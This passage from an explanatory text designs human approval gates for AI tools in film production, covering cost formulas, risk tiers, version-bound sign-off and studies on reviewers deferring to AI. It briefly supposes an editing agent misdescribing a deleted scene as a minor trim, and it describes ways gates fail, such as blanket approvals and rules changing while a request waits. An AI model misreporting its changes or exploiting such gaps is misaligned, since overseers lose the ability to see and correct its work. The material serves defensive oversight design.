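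Lonkar concludes from this that no single confidence threshold suits every decision. A company could not sensibly require approval whenever a tool's confidence is below 95%, because a 2% chance of error may be acceptable for a poster but far too high for a line that accuses a real hospital of killing patients.

#### Cheaper and shorter reviews

The company can also lower the cost of the review. If the art director looks at twenty posters on one page, c might fall from $40 to $10. The gate would then pay even if she caught only 30% of the faults, because the left side would be $28.80 and the right side $14.90. But if the quicker look meant she caught only 10%, the gate would lose money again.

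*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how many errors an AI reviewer caught in AI drafts with partial and full checks. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Among 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

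By these figures, if 2% of drafts are faulty, one lookup takes three minutes and saves almost four on average, while a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 12. So a single lookup can be worthwhile when a full check is not. People may be worse than this reviewer at choosing the most suspicious line, and 25 drafts is a small sample.

A review also delays more work when the reviewer is busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models drafts waiting for a person's attention and counts the delay that each review causes for the drafts behind it. As the queue grows, a draft has to be riskier before it is worth checking. A poster that was worth checking a month earlier may not be worth checking in the last week before delivery. The company should be careful with this argument, though, since people in a hurry may also write worse prompts, which would raise p.

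#### A gate can weaken other gates

The formula treats each gate separately, but the same person may handle many of them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to divide image-classification tasks between an AI and a simulated expert who gets tired. In one version, the expert's accuracy started at 80%, rose to 95% after a short warm-up, then fell towards 50% as the expert classified more images. Software that accounted for fatigue got more answers right than existing methods that assumed constant accuracy. The fatigue curves were assumptions based on psychological research, so the results don't show how fast a film editor tires.

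They do suggest a cost that the poster calculation left out. Suppose the art director also approves one important generated shot a day, with a 5% chance of a fault and $100,000 at stake. If reviewing the posters tires her enough to lower her chance of catching a fault in that shot from 60% to 50%, the company loses an extra $500 a day on average. To make up for that, the company would need to save $12.70 on each of 40 posters a day.

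#### An altered performance

Suppose software changes the nurse's expression during her farewell from grief to relief. These numbers are also invented. The chance of a fault is 10%, and the reviewer catches 60% of faults. A released fault costs $200,000, and fixing it now costs $1,000. Review costs $500, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good versions, at $2,000 each. The left side is $11,940 and the right side is $590, so the expected saving from sign-off is about twenty times its expected cost.

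But if the software improves until only one altered performance in 1,000 has a fault, the left side falls to about $119 and the right side stays near $600. By the formula, the company should stop asking. That would make sense for a poster, but the actor has a right to refuse however rarely the software makes mistakes. She might object even to a flawless version, because she played the scene as grief and does not want audiences to think she chose relief. The producer can use the formula to decide how carefully to check the picture, but not whether to ask her.

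### Losses, small faults and guesses

A company will naturally include its own losses in L, but other people may bear some of the harm. Suppose the face on the poster resembles a real person, and the poster advertises a clinic for sexually transmitted infections. With a hit rate of 30%, the gate was not worth its cost when L was $5,000. If the company adds $3,000 to L for the harm to that person, the left side becomes $46.80 and the gate is worth its cost. The $3,000 is arbitrary, but leaving the person out sets the harm at zero, which is certainly wrong.

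The formula also gives only the average loss, which is $100 for both a 2% chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million. A large studio can absorb either loss, but losing $10 million could close a small company. A company should require sign-off on any decision that risks a loss it could not survive, even if the average loss is low.

Small faults cause a different problem because they can build on each other. Removing a two-second pause does no harm, but removing 300 of them could make every conversation in the hospital sound rushed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The average cost per action is:

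(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the basic harm from an unreviewed one. β sets how strongly errors add to each other. If β is zero, the company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is smaller. If β is above zero, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the book's example, h is a third of c, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

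The saving in that example is small. Suppose a review costs $3, the basic harm is $1, and the agent makes 2,000 changes. If β is about 1.28, which gives the book's result, reviewing a fifth of the changes costs roughly $4,440 in total, compared with $4,560 for reviewing none and $6,000 for reviewing all of them. The model also assumes that reviewers catch everything. The example gives a reason not to review every trim, but only a weak reason to review a fifth instead of none.

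A better reason for sampling is that the company does not know p. Nobody has published fault rates for generated posters, and L is almost as hard to estimate. Baudin says that damage to a manufacturer's reputation makes up most of the cost of accepting a defective part, and that this damage is hard to quantify. If p for the poster could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, and L anywhere from $1,000 to $20,000, the left side could be as low as $2.40 or as high as $475, so a producer who wants to avoid a gate can choose numbers that make it look wasteful.

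It therefore helps to work backwards. The company can calculate the fault rate at which the gate breaks even, then check a random sample to see whether the real rate is lower. Finding no faults in a small sample proves little. Lonkar gives the number of faultless items needed to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below a limit η:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − η)

For the poster's break-even rate of about 1.6%, the company needs 191 posters in a row without a fault if the checker misses nothing, or 319 if she catches only 60% of faults. The posters must also be independent, because 191 versions of one design would be closer to a single test. Lonkar advises setting the limit before looking at any results, which would stop the producer from raising it after a bad sample.

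### Where in the production order a gate belongs

The same review can be worth much less later in production, because R rises as the work goes on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that cutting the nurse's farewell is a mistake, and that releasing the episode without it would then cost $60,000. The head writer would catch the mistake 60% of the time. Before the shoot, putting the scene back costs $500, so her review saves 0.1 × 0.6 × $59,500, or $3,570, before subtracting the cost of the review itself. After the crew has taken down the hospital set, putting the scene back costs $45,000, so the same review saves only $900.

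A very early gate is wasteful too. If the script goes through five drafts, the head writer could end up approving the cut five times, even though the scene is easy to restore until the assistant director schedules the shoot. The scene may also change between drafts, making an early approval out of date. The gate usually works best just before the step that makes the choice hard to reverse.

Factories use similar rules. *When to Inspect!* summarises some from a 1994 review by K. Tang and J. Tang, and each one has a parallel in film:

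- Inspect after a step that often produces faults. A company could check a new dialogue tool's first scenes more closely than its hundredth.
- Inspect before a costly step. The production designer should approve a generated set design before carpenters build it.
- Inspect before a step that a fault could jam. If software merges two characters in the script, someone should approve the merger before the casting and costume departments start work.
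- Inspect before a step that hides faults. Once the sound mixers have blended a generated line with music and room noise, a listener may not notice that the actor never said it.

Builders also follow the last of these rules. Acumen's *Mandatory inspections*, part of an Australian guide for architects, describes points where construction must wait for an inspection, usually because later work will cover up what the inspector needs to see.

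For a film, this suggests gates before the company turns down a script, before it schedules the shoot, before the crew takes down a set, before picture lock and before delivery. Each gate would cover only the choices that the next step makes hard to undo.

Sign-off doesn't work for skew across scripts at any point in this order. A single script doesn't reveal the skew, so d is close to zero and the gate is never worthwhile, however large L is. The company needs a portfolio audit instead, ideally before it commits to a tool and its prompts for a new season, because correcting a prompt at that point changes every later script. After the shoot, the company would have to recast actors one by one to fix the skew.

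### Published schemes for sorting AI decisions

Several organisations already sort AI decisions by risk, though mostly outside film. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, divided requests to its own IT helpdesk. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

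About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off before it acts. Dayos does not let the agent work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can run such a scheme but does not show whether the requests are in the right tiers.

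Canada's federal government sorts automated decisions into four levels by their effects. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, software could decide without a person at the two lower levels, where the effects are usually reversible and brief or short-term. At the two upper levels, a person had to make the final decision. Before a system could operate at these levels, it also needed approval from the department's deputy head at the third level or from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at the fourth. At a studio, the equivalent would be an executive signing off on the trimming agent itself.

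Departments determine a system's impact level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which turns answers to questions about rights, health, economic interests and reversibility into a percentage score. Lonkar warns that adding up scores can hide a failure in one area behind good results in another, and recommends separate limits that a system must meet whatever its total. For a film, consent should be one of these limits. Otherwise a copied voice could get a low risk score because the line is short, cheap and easy to remove.

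Netflix sorts uses of AI mainly by whether the material is temporary and whose rights it affects. Cartoon Brew reports that Netflix's guide treats mood boards, concept sketches and incidental posters as low risk if they use no copyrighted material or personal data. According to TV Technology, partners must ask for guidance if their answer on any of Netflix's principles is no or "unsure". Treating the two answers alike is sensible because estimating p and L involves guesswork.

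Designers of AI agents have reached a similar default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows others automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Overly broad categories block safe actions, while overly narrow ones take a lot of upkeep. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for a person to review actions that are unfamiliar or that the software is unsure about, and for a limit on each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed that limit, the company has to slow the software down or find more reviewers.

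Reversibility matters in nearly all these schemes, but they guard against different harms. Canada's levels reflect harm to the public, while Dayos was mostly protecting its own systems. A film company has to consider its own losses and harm to the people whose work and faces it uses.

### A proposed sorting for scripts and scenes

The sorting below is a proposal, not an industry standard. It uses five tiers:

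- **Free use:** nobody has to record or approve anything.
- **Logged use:** the software keeps a record, but nobody has to check it.
- **Sampled review:** a person checks a random share of the decisions.
- **Single sign-off:** one named person must approve the decision before it takes effect.
- **Joint sign-off:** the person who answers for the work must approve it, and the person whose face, voice or name is involved must consent.

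| Decision | Proposed tier | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest alternative lines to a writer | Free use | No check | She discards most of them and rewrites the rest |
| Generate storyboard pictures | Free use | No check | They are temporary, provided that they copy no real person |
| Remove hiss from a recording or a wire from a shot | Logged use | During editing | There is usually a correct answer, and the editor can restore the original |
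| Write notes on a draft | Logged use | Before the writer gets them | She can ignore the notes, but should know that software wrote them |
| Rank submitted scripts | Sampled review | Before the company turns any down | Nobody would otherwise discover the good scripts it ranked low |
| Make hundreds of small trims | Sampled review | Before picture lock | Each is harmless, but together they can change the pace |
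| Put a poster in the background of a finished shot | Single sign-off by the art director | Before the shot is final | The gate pays if she catches at least 47% of faults, on the invented figures |
| Add generated dialogue to the shooting script | Single sign-off by the head writer | Before the shoot | Actors, crew and later scenes will depend on it |
| Cut the nurse's last scene | Single sign-off by the head writer, or by the holder of final cut after the shoot | Before scheduling, or before picture lock | The cut changes the story, and restoring the scene becomes expensive |
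| Give an actor new lines in a copied voice | Joint sign-off by the actor and the producer | Before generating the lines, and again before release | The voice belongs to her, and the producer answers for the scene |
| Change the emotion in a performance | Joint sign-off by the actor and the holder of final cut | Before picture lock | Audiences will take the new expression for her acting |
| Credit a writer for a script with generated passages | Joint sign-off by the writer and the producer | Before the credits are final | Her reputation and the company's copyright both depend on who wrote what |
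| Give a released film a new ending | Joint sign-off by the owner and the director | Before the new version is announced | The owner holds the rights, but audiences will credit the director with the ending |

It was hard to decide whether ranking scripts needs sign-off. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, keeps people in charge of both shortlisting and the final choice of candidates. By that standard, a person should approve every script rejection. But an executive who approves 480 rejections from a list of scores has not reviewed the scripts, and reading them all would make the tool pointless. It is more realistic to have someone read a random 30 of the rejected scripts. If she finds several good ones, the company should stop rejecting scripts based on the software's ranking.

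Owners are likely to dispute the last row, as the *Raanjhanaa* case suggests. If they keep the final decision, the director should at least be able to remove his name before the announcement.

A decision can also move between tiers. A storyboard picture that ends up in the finished film needs the same sign-off as any other generated shot. The company could move posters down to sampled review after 191 independent posters in a row have no faults, then move them back up when it changes the tool. Until someone assigns a decision to a tier, it should need single sign-off.

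## Building an approval gate into a production tool

Sorting decisions into tiers only helps if the software waits for a person's answer before continuing. Most of the parts for an approval gate already exist in the databases that visual effects teams use to track shots and the websites where programmers review code. Suppose an editor asks the agent for a 42-minute episode after the hospital drama has been shot. The agent's new version leaves out the nurse's farewell, so the gate has to keep that version from replacing the old one until someone approves it.

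### From proposal to record

The agent should be able to save proposals but not to change the approved episode. The gate then works as follows:

1. Save the proposed change as a new version with its own identifier, and leave the last approved version in use.
2. Look up the tier for this kind of decision. If no tier fits, require single sign-off.
3. If the tier requires sign-off, hold the new version and every step that depends on it.
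4. Show the change to the named person.
5. Act on her answer:
   - If she approves, check that the version is still the one she saw, then put it into use.
   - If she amends it, save the result as a new version and return to step 2.
   - If she refuses, keep the last approved version and send her reason to whoever asked for the change.
   - If she escalates it, or doesn't answer by the deadline, pass it to the next person with authority and keep holding.
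6. Record the version, the answer, the reason, the person's name and the time.
7. If anyone later changes the approved material, or a scene that the approval relied on, cancel the approval and return to step 2.

For joint sign-off, step 5 needs a yes from everyone involved. Frame.io, Adobe's video review service, can already work this way. According to Adobe's *Review and approve with the Frame.io viewer*, a document is approved only when every assigned approver has approved it.

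Step 2 can easily fail if the gate relies on the agent's own description, because the agent can list the loss of the farewell as a trim, and then nobody will see it. The gate should check facts about the change, such as whether a whole scene has gone, whether a named character has lost her last appearance, or whether a face or voice is different. It will still miss some changes. If the rules flag 90% of the changes that need sign-off, and the producer catches 60% of the faults in those she sees, the gate catches only 54% of the faults overall.

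The agent's new version may also contain 14 harmless trims. The producer should be able to accept the trims and keep the farewell, so the gate has to present the changes separately. If she can only accept or refuse the whole version, she will probably accept it an hour before delivery.

The deadline rule keeps silence from counting as approval. A production needs deadlines, but a missed one should lead to a reminder or a different approver, never to release. Some tools make it easy to release work automatically when time runs out. *Deployments and environments*, from the code-hosting website GitHub, describes a wait timer that holds a job for one minute to 30 days. A studio that used only such a timer would release the cut when the time ran out, even if the producer was on holiday and hadn't approved it.

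The request must also reach the producer early enough for the editor to make another cut if she refuses.

### Tying approval to one version

Suppose the producer approves the 42-minute cut on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent removes another eight seconds to fit a sponsor's message. If the tracker still lists the episode as approved, her approval is attached to a cut she has never seen.

Programmers have the same problem when code changes after a reviewer has approved it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that records the exact set of changes a reviewer approved. If that set changes, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the change until someone approves it again. The Open Source Security Foundation recommends this setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because without it faulty code can slip in after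 the review, and an attacker can wait for approval before adding something dangerous.

A production tool can do the same with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single frame changes the hash, so the gate can check that the version about to go into the episode has the same hash as the version the producer watched. But exporting the same cut in another video format also changes the hash. The tool should calculate the hash from the source files and the list of edits. Otherwise, people will have to approve identical pictures again and will learn to approve them without looking.

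Frame.io, by contrast, lets a reviewer choose "Approve with changes" when it is connected to Workfront, Adobe's project management software. According to Adobe's *Get started with asset review and approval with Frame.io*, the material is then ready to use once the changes are made, with no further approval. That is sensible for a misspelled name in the credits. But if the producer's note is "make the farewell shorter", whoever carries it out decides which of the nurse's lines to cut.

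An approval can also go out of date when the scene itself stays the same. The producer might agree to cut the farewell because a colleague later mentions that the nurse has moved to Leeds. If someone then cuts the colleague's line, the nurse disappears without explanation. GitHub's setting also cancels an approval if the shared code underneath the change has changed since the review. Copied literally, that rule would cancel every approval in an episode whenever anybody edited a scene. It would be more practical to store a short list of the scenes each approval relied on, and cancel the approval only when one of those changes.

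### What the reviewer needs to see

The display should compare the new version with the last approved one, not with the previous draft. Suppose an agent takes five seconds out of a two-minute farewell in each of eight drafts. Every draft looks much like the one before, but by the eighth the farewell has lost 40 seconds, a third of its length. When the agent removes a whole scene, the new version doesn't show what was cut, so the display has to play the missing scene along with what comes before and after it.

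The prompt shows the reviewer which choices a person made and which the model filled in, such as a surgeon's race or sex. A list of the reference pictures, voice recordings and earlier scenes used to make the shot may reveal a face or voice that the company has no permission to use.

The producer should also see alternatives that the agent rejected. Without them, she can compare the cut only with an episode that is four minutes too long. The agent could also have reached 42 minutes by shortening an argument in the car park and two walks down a corridor, and she might prefer that. Two or three alternatives are enough if they differ in substance. Somebody has to check from time to time that they do and that they are good enough to consider, because the producer has little real choice between one decent cut and two terrible ones.

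The last item lists the later scenes that the change affects. Software can find the line about Leeds by searching the script for the nurse's name, but it may miss the shot of her empty locker, so the reviewer should treat the list as a starting point.

The person who wants the approval shouldn't be the only one to describe the change. In Flow Production Tracking, Autodesk's shot-tracking database, whoever shares a clip with a client can write a "Reason for Review" next to it. This gives the client useful context, but "tightened for pace" and "removes the nurse's last scene" can describe the same edit. The gate could generate a plain list of differences and put the editor's explanation underneath.

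### Who should sign

Sorting decisions by tier assigns each one to a role, such as the holder of final cut. The gate needs the name of the person in that role and of a deputy with equal authority. Without a deputy, someone will borrow the approver's password the first time the approver is out sick for a week.

The person who wrote the prompt is a poor choice for the only reviewer. She knows what she meant, so she may read it into a scene that doesn't convey it. She is also less likely to notice what she left out of the prompt, and if she has already rejected dozens of versions, she has a reason to be satisfied with the next one. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that the drafts may also have changed her opinion.

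GitHub can bar people from approving their own work. One setting stops whoever started a release from approving it, so that at least two people are involved. Another requires the latest code changes to be approved by someone other than the person who made them. The second rule would be useful when a producer rewrites a generated line while reviewing it, because she has become one of its writers and somebody else should read it before it goes into the script.

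On many series, though, the head writer will have written the prompt herself, and nobody else has the authority to decide. The company can separate checking from deciding. Another writer reads the scene and records any objections, then the head writer answers them and signs, so that the record contains both names. This works only if the other writer can safely be blunt, which rules out the head writer's assistant.

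Senior people will sometimes want to skip the gate. GitHub's rules for shared code don't apply to administrators by default, although a company can change that. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, anyone who forces a release past its checks is asked for a written comment and must click a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". A studio should likewise record who bypassed the gate in an emergency and why, and never log the bypass as an approval.

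### What existing tools provide

Production trackers already store most of what a gate needs. Autodesk's *Tracking statuses for client-side productions* recommends that each new version of a shot start as "Pending Review". The version can then move to "Pending Director Review" and on to "Viewed" or "Final Approved". The separate "Viewed" status is helpful because a director may watch a shot without approving it.

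When someone marks a version "Final Approved", Flow can automatically give the whole shot the same status. If an artist uploads another version the next day, that version starts as "Pending Review", but the shot may still look finished to anyone who checks only the shot list. A studio would have to add a rule that withdraws the shot's approval when a new version replaces the approved one.

Flow's website for clients has an "Approve" button and an "Unapprove" button for mistakes, and it notifies everyone on the playlist by email. Autodesk's *Client Review Site overview for clients* says that a comment is optional. Skipping the comment saves time on ordinary shots, but a gate for important decisions should require a sentence of explanation. In May 2025 Autodesk released a test version of a newer review function that lets people watch and annotate material together. Autodesk's *Creative Review*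 explains that an administrator chooses which roles can use it. This setting controls who can join a review, but not who makes the final decision.

In ftrack, a competing tracker, clients can click "Approve" or "Require Changes". According to ftrack's *Approving Asset Versions*, a user can convert those clicks into version statuses when transferring the feedback after the session. Until then, the tracker doesn't show that a client has refused a shot, so a studio that connected an agent to the tracker would have to keep the shot on hold. Internal reviews are simpler because ftrack saves their notes directly on the version, according to its *Review overview*.

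However, a status in the tracker is only a label, so unless the studio connects the tracker to the agent, the agent can publish a shot still marked "Pending Review". Agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for building agents, provide a way to stop the agent for approval. OpenAI describes approval in its framework as a pause that lasts until a person approves or rejects the action. The program can save its state, shut down and continue days later. In an example from the internet company Cloudflare, the program waits up to seven days for approval of an expense and returns the approver's name, which the gate must record.

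LangChain, another framework, lets a person approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question from the agent. The action stays on hold until someone responds. But LangChain's *Human in the loop* guide describes some ways the pause can fail. For example, a developer can require approval only in certain cases, and the software applies that rule again when the agent resumes. Suppose the rule covers cuts longer than ten seconds, and the agent is waiting for an answer about a 20-second cut. If someone raises the limit to 30 seconds in the meantime, the agent will make the cut even if the producer has rejected it. The gate therefore has to keep applying the rule that was in place when the request arrived.

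Sending several answers at once can cause a different fault. If one answer is invalid, the software may act on the others but still list them as pending. If the person then answers those again, the software will act on them twice. An editing agent, for example, could trim the same pause twice.

Convenience settings can weaken a gate too. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes an option to approve every use of a tool for the rest of the run. If the producer chooses it after approving a harmless trim, the agent can use the same tool to delete the farewell scene without asking her. A single approval can also cover a batch of computer actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A studio should disable blanket approval for any tool that needs sign-off, and give the agent separate tools for trimming a shot and deleting a scene.

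Trackers and frameworks do not record what happens to a file after it leaves the studio. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for provenance records that can travel with images, sound and video. A C2PA record can list the software that made a file, its source files and its edits, including any use of a generative model. The record also contains a hash of the content and a digital signature, so others can detect later changes.

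C2PA records show where a shot came from, but not whether anyone thought about it. The signature usually belongs to the company or the software maker, not to the producer who approved the shot. Many websites strip the records when they convert an uploaded video. The studio should therefore keep its own approval log and store the hash of each approved version there, which links the log to the C2PA record.

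### Trials of ways to make review real

The gate can ensure that the right person answers, but she may still click "approve" without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to prevent this. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it.

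| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Interrupted in one of three ways | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | Does not apply |

The interruptions helped, but people who never saw the AI's wrong suggestions still did much better. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the interrupted group did no better than the group that saw the suggestion at once. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods, so a studio can't conclude that deciding first works better than a short wait. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more. People also tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they resisted its errors better, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a gate.

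Other experiments give some support for deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it after.

However, a reviewer who commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's advice may defend that opinion even when the advice is good. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images. Some recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings, while others saw the findings from the start. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

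People also give way after forming their own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with those they gave after seeing an AI's. The study measured how far each expert moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own estimate)

On average, the experts moved about half (0.51) of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. An expert who started at 20% and saw the AI suggest 60% would typically have settled near 40%. The experts moved further towards the AI under time pressure, which is when film crews do much of their approving.

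*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that hides the model's answer until the accountant has recorded her own estimate, the evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100%. The paper leaves open how this affects her judgement, since it could also fix a wrong first estimate in her mind. The procedure does record what she thought before the software influenced her. It would also suit script ranking, where a reader can write a verdict before seeing the score. For the farewell scene, the producer could first watch the old version and write one sentence on what the scene contributes.

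Questions that force the reviewer to think have weaker support. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

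The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not the group with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks gave the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the group that received them made the most mistakes. A studio that adds a question such as "What does this cut assume the audience already knows?" should therefore test whether the question improves reviewers' decisions.

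#### Planted faults and second readers

Planted faults can test whether reviewers notice errors. Airport software adds the image of a fictional weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Anthropic similarly replaced one permission request with a dangerous command, and most testers missed it. For a film, an editor could give a nurse in the script a second wedding ring or have her greet a stranger by name.

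If reviewers catch around 60% of planted faults, the studio needs to plant about 92 to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, which takes 12 working days at eight a day. The faults should vary, since a reviewer who is good at spotting errors involving rings may still overlook a line that contradicts last week's episode. Reviewers should know that the studio plants faults. The gate must block versions with planted faults even if a reviewer approves them, or one will eventually go on air.

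The planted faults may also make people more alert, because people tend to miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. If eight of the day's 400 shots are faulty and the studio adds eight more faulty ones, the share of faulty shots rises from 2% to almost 4%.

A second reader doubles the reading time but can catch some of what the first one missed. Two readers who each catch 60% of faults would together catch 84% if they worked independently, though people who share assumptions will do worse. But if either can stop a shot, and each wrongly stops 5% of sound ones, the number of sound shots they stop per day rises from about 20 to 38.

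Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening suggests a way to reduce reviewers' workload. The trial reported its first results, on about 80,000 women, in 2023. In one group, two radiologists read every image. In the other, software scored the images for risk, and only the riskiest got two readers. The second group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the first. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much assigning second readers by risk contributed to the higher detection rate. The results suggest that a studio could reserve second reviewers for the shots most likely to contain a fault, provided that somebody has tested the software's scores.

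### Reviewing 400 shots a day

If a production generates 400 shots a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds is enough to watch a five-second shot next to the old version and glance at the prompt, but not to consider the alternatives or check later scenes.

The studio might have her look at a random 50 instead, which takes 25 minutes. If 2% of shots are faulty, the chance that one random shot is sound is 0.98, and the chance that all 50 are sound is:

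0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The sample contains no faulty shot about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewer needs 149 shots, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Reviewing that many takes about an hour and a quarter.

These figures are based on a long-run fault rate of 2% for the tool. If exactly eight of the day's 400 shots are faulty, a sample of 50 misses them all about 34% of the time, and a sample of 124 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The results differ because each fault-free shot she removes from the pile slightly raises the share of faulty shots left.

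The reviewer's mistakes have a larger effect. If she recognises only 60% of the faulty shots she sees, she will find none in a sample of 50 shots 55% of the time, and she needs to review 249 shots for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. Reviewing that many takes just over two hours, which uses up much of the time saved by sampling.

A sample of 149 shots contains, on average, three of the eight faulty ones, and the other five go into the film unless the studio takes further steps. The sample serves as a test of the whole batch, so if the reviewer finds a surgeon with six fingers, the studio should hold every shot made with the same model and settings and similar prompts until someone has checked them. The software should pick the sample only after the batch is complete, so that nobody can fill it with good shots.

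Sampling is wrong for shots that need sign-off, because a person is supposed to decide on each one. Suppose 40 of the 400 shots introduce a character or alter a performance. The reviewer could spend two minutes on each of those, then 30 seconds on each of 149 random shots from the remaining 360. That would take about 2 hours and 35 minutes, which is less than spending 30 seconds on all 400, and she would have four times as long for each of the shots that matter most. If the production doesn't have that much reviewer time, it has to generate fewer shots or find another reviewer.

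### Signs that the gate has become a formality

An approval rate, such as Anthropic's 97%, can't distinguish careful review from careless review. The log and the planted faults allow better measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | Planted faults refused, as a share of all planted faults | The rate is low, or falls during the day |
| Viewing time | Time the reviewer had the version open, compared with its running time | She approves scenes faster than they play |
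| Faults found later | Approved shots that turn out to be faulty, as a share of all approved shots | The share rises while the approval rate stays the same |
| Changes of mind | Cases where she gave up her own first answer for the software's, as a share of all disagreements | She nearly always gives way, even when the software is wrong |
| Refusals that held | Refused changes that stayed out of the film, as a share of all refusals | Refused changes appear in the film anyway |
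| Bypasses and late approvals | Changes released without approval, or approved after release | They become common before deadlines |
| Self-approval | Changes approved only by the person who wrote the prompt | The share grows |

No single measure in the table is enough. A reviewer can leave a scene open without looking at it, and a low rate of later faults may only mean that nobody looked for them. If the studio sets a target for refusals, she can meet it by sending back good shots. Results on planted faults are harder to fake, and even ten planted faults can reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of faults would catch two or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time.

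A poor result may come from the reviewer's workload or lack of authority rather than carelessness. If she catches eight of ten planted faults in the morning but only two of ten after her 300th shot, the studio should try shortening her queue before it considers replacing her. If she catches nearly all of them but half the changes she refuses still reach the broadcast version, she is doing her job, but the studio has not given her the authority to block changes.
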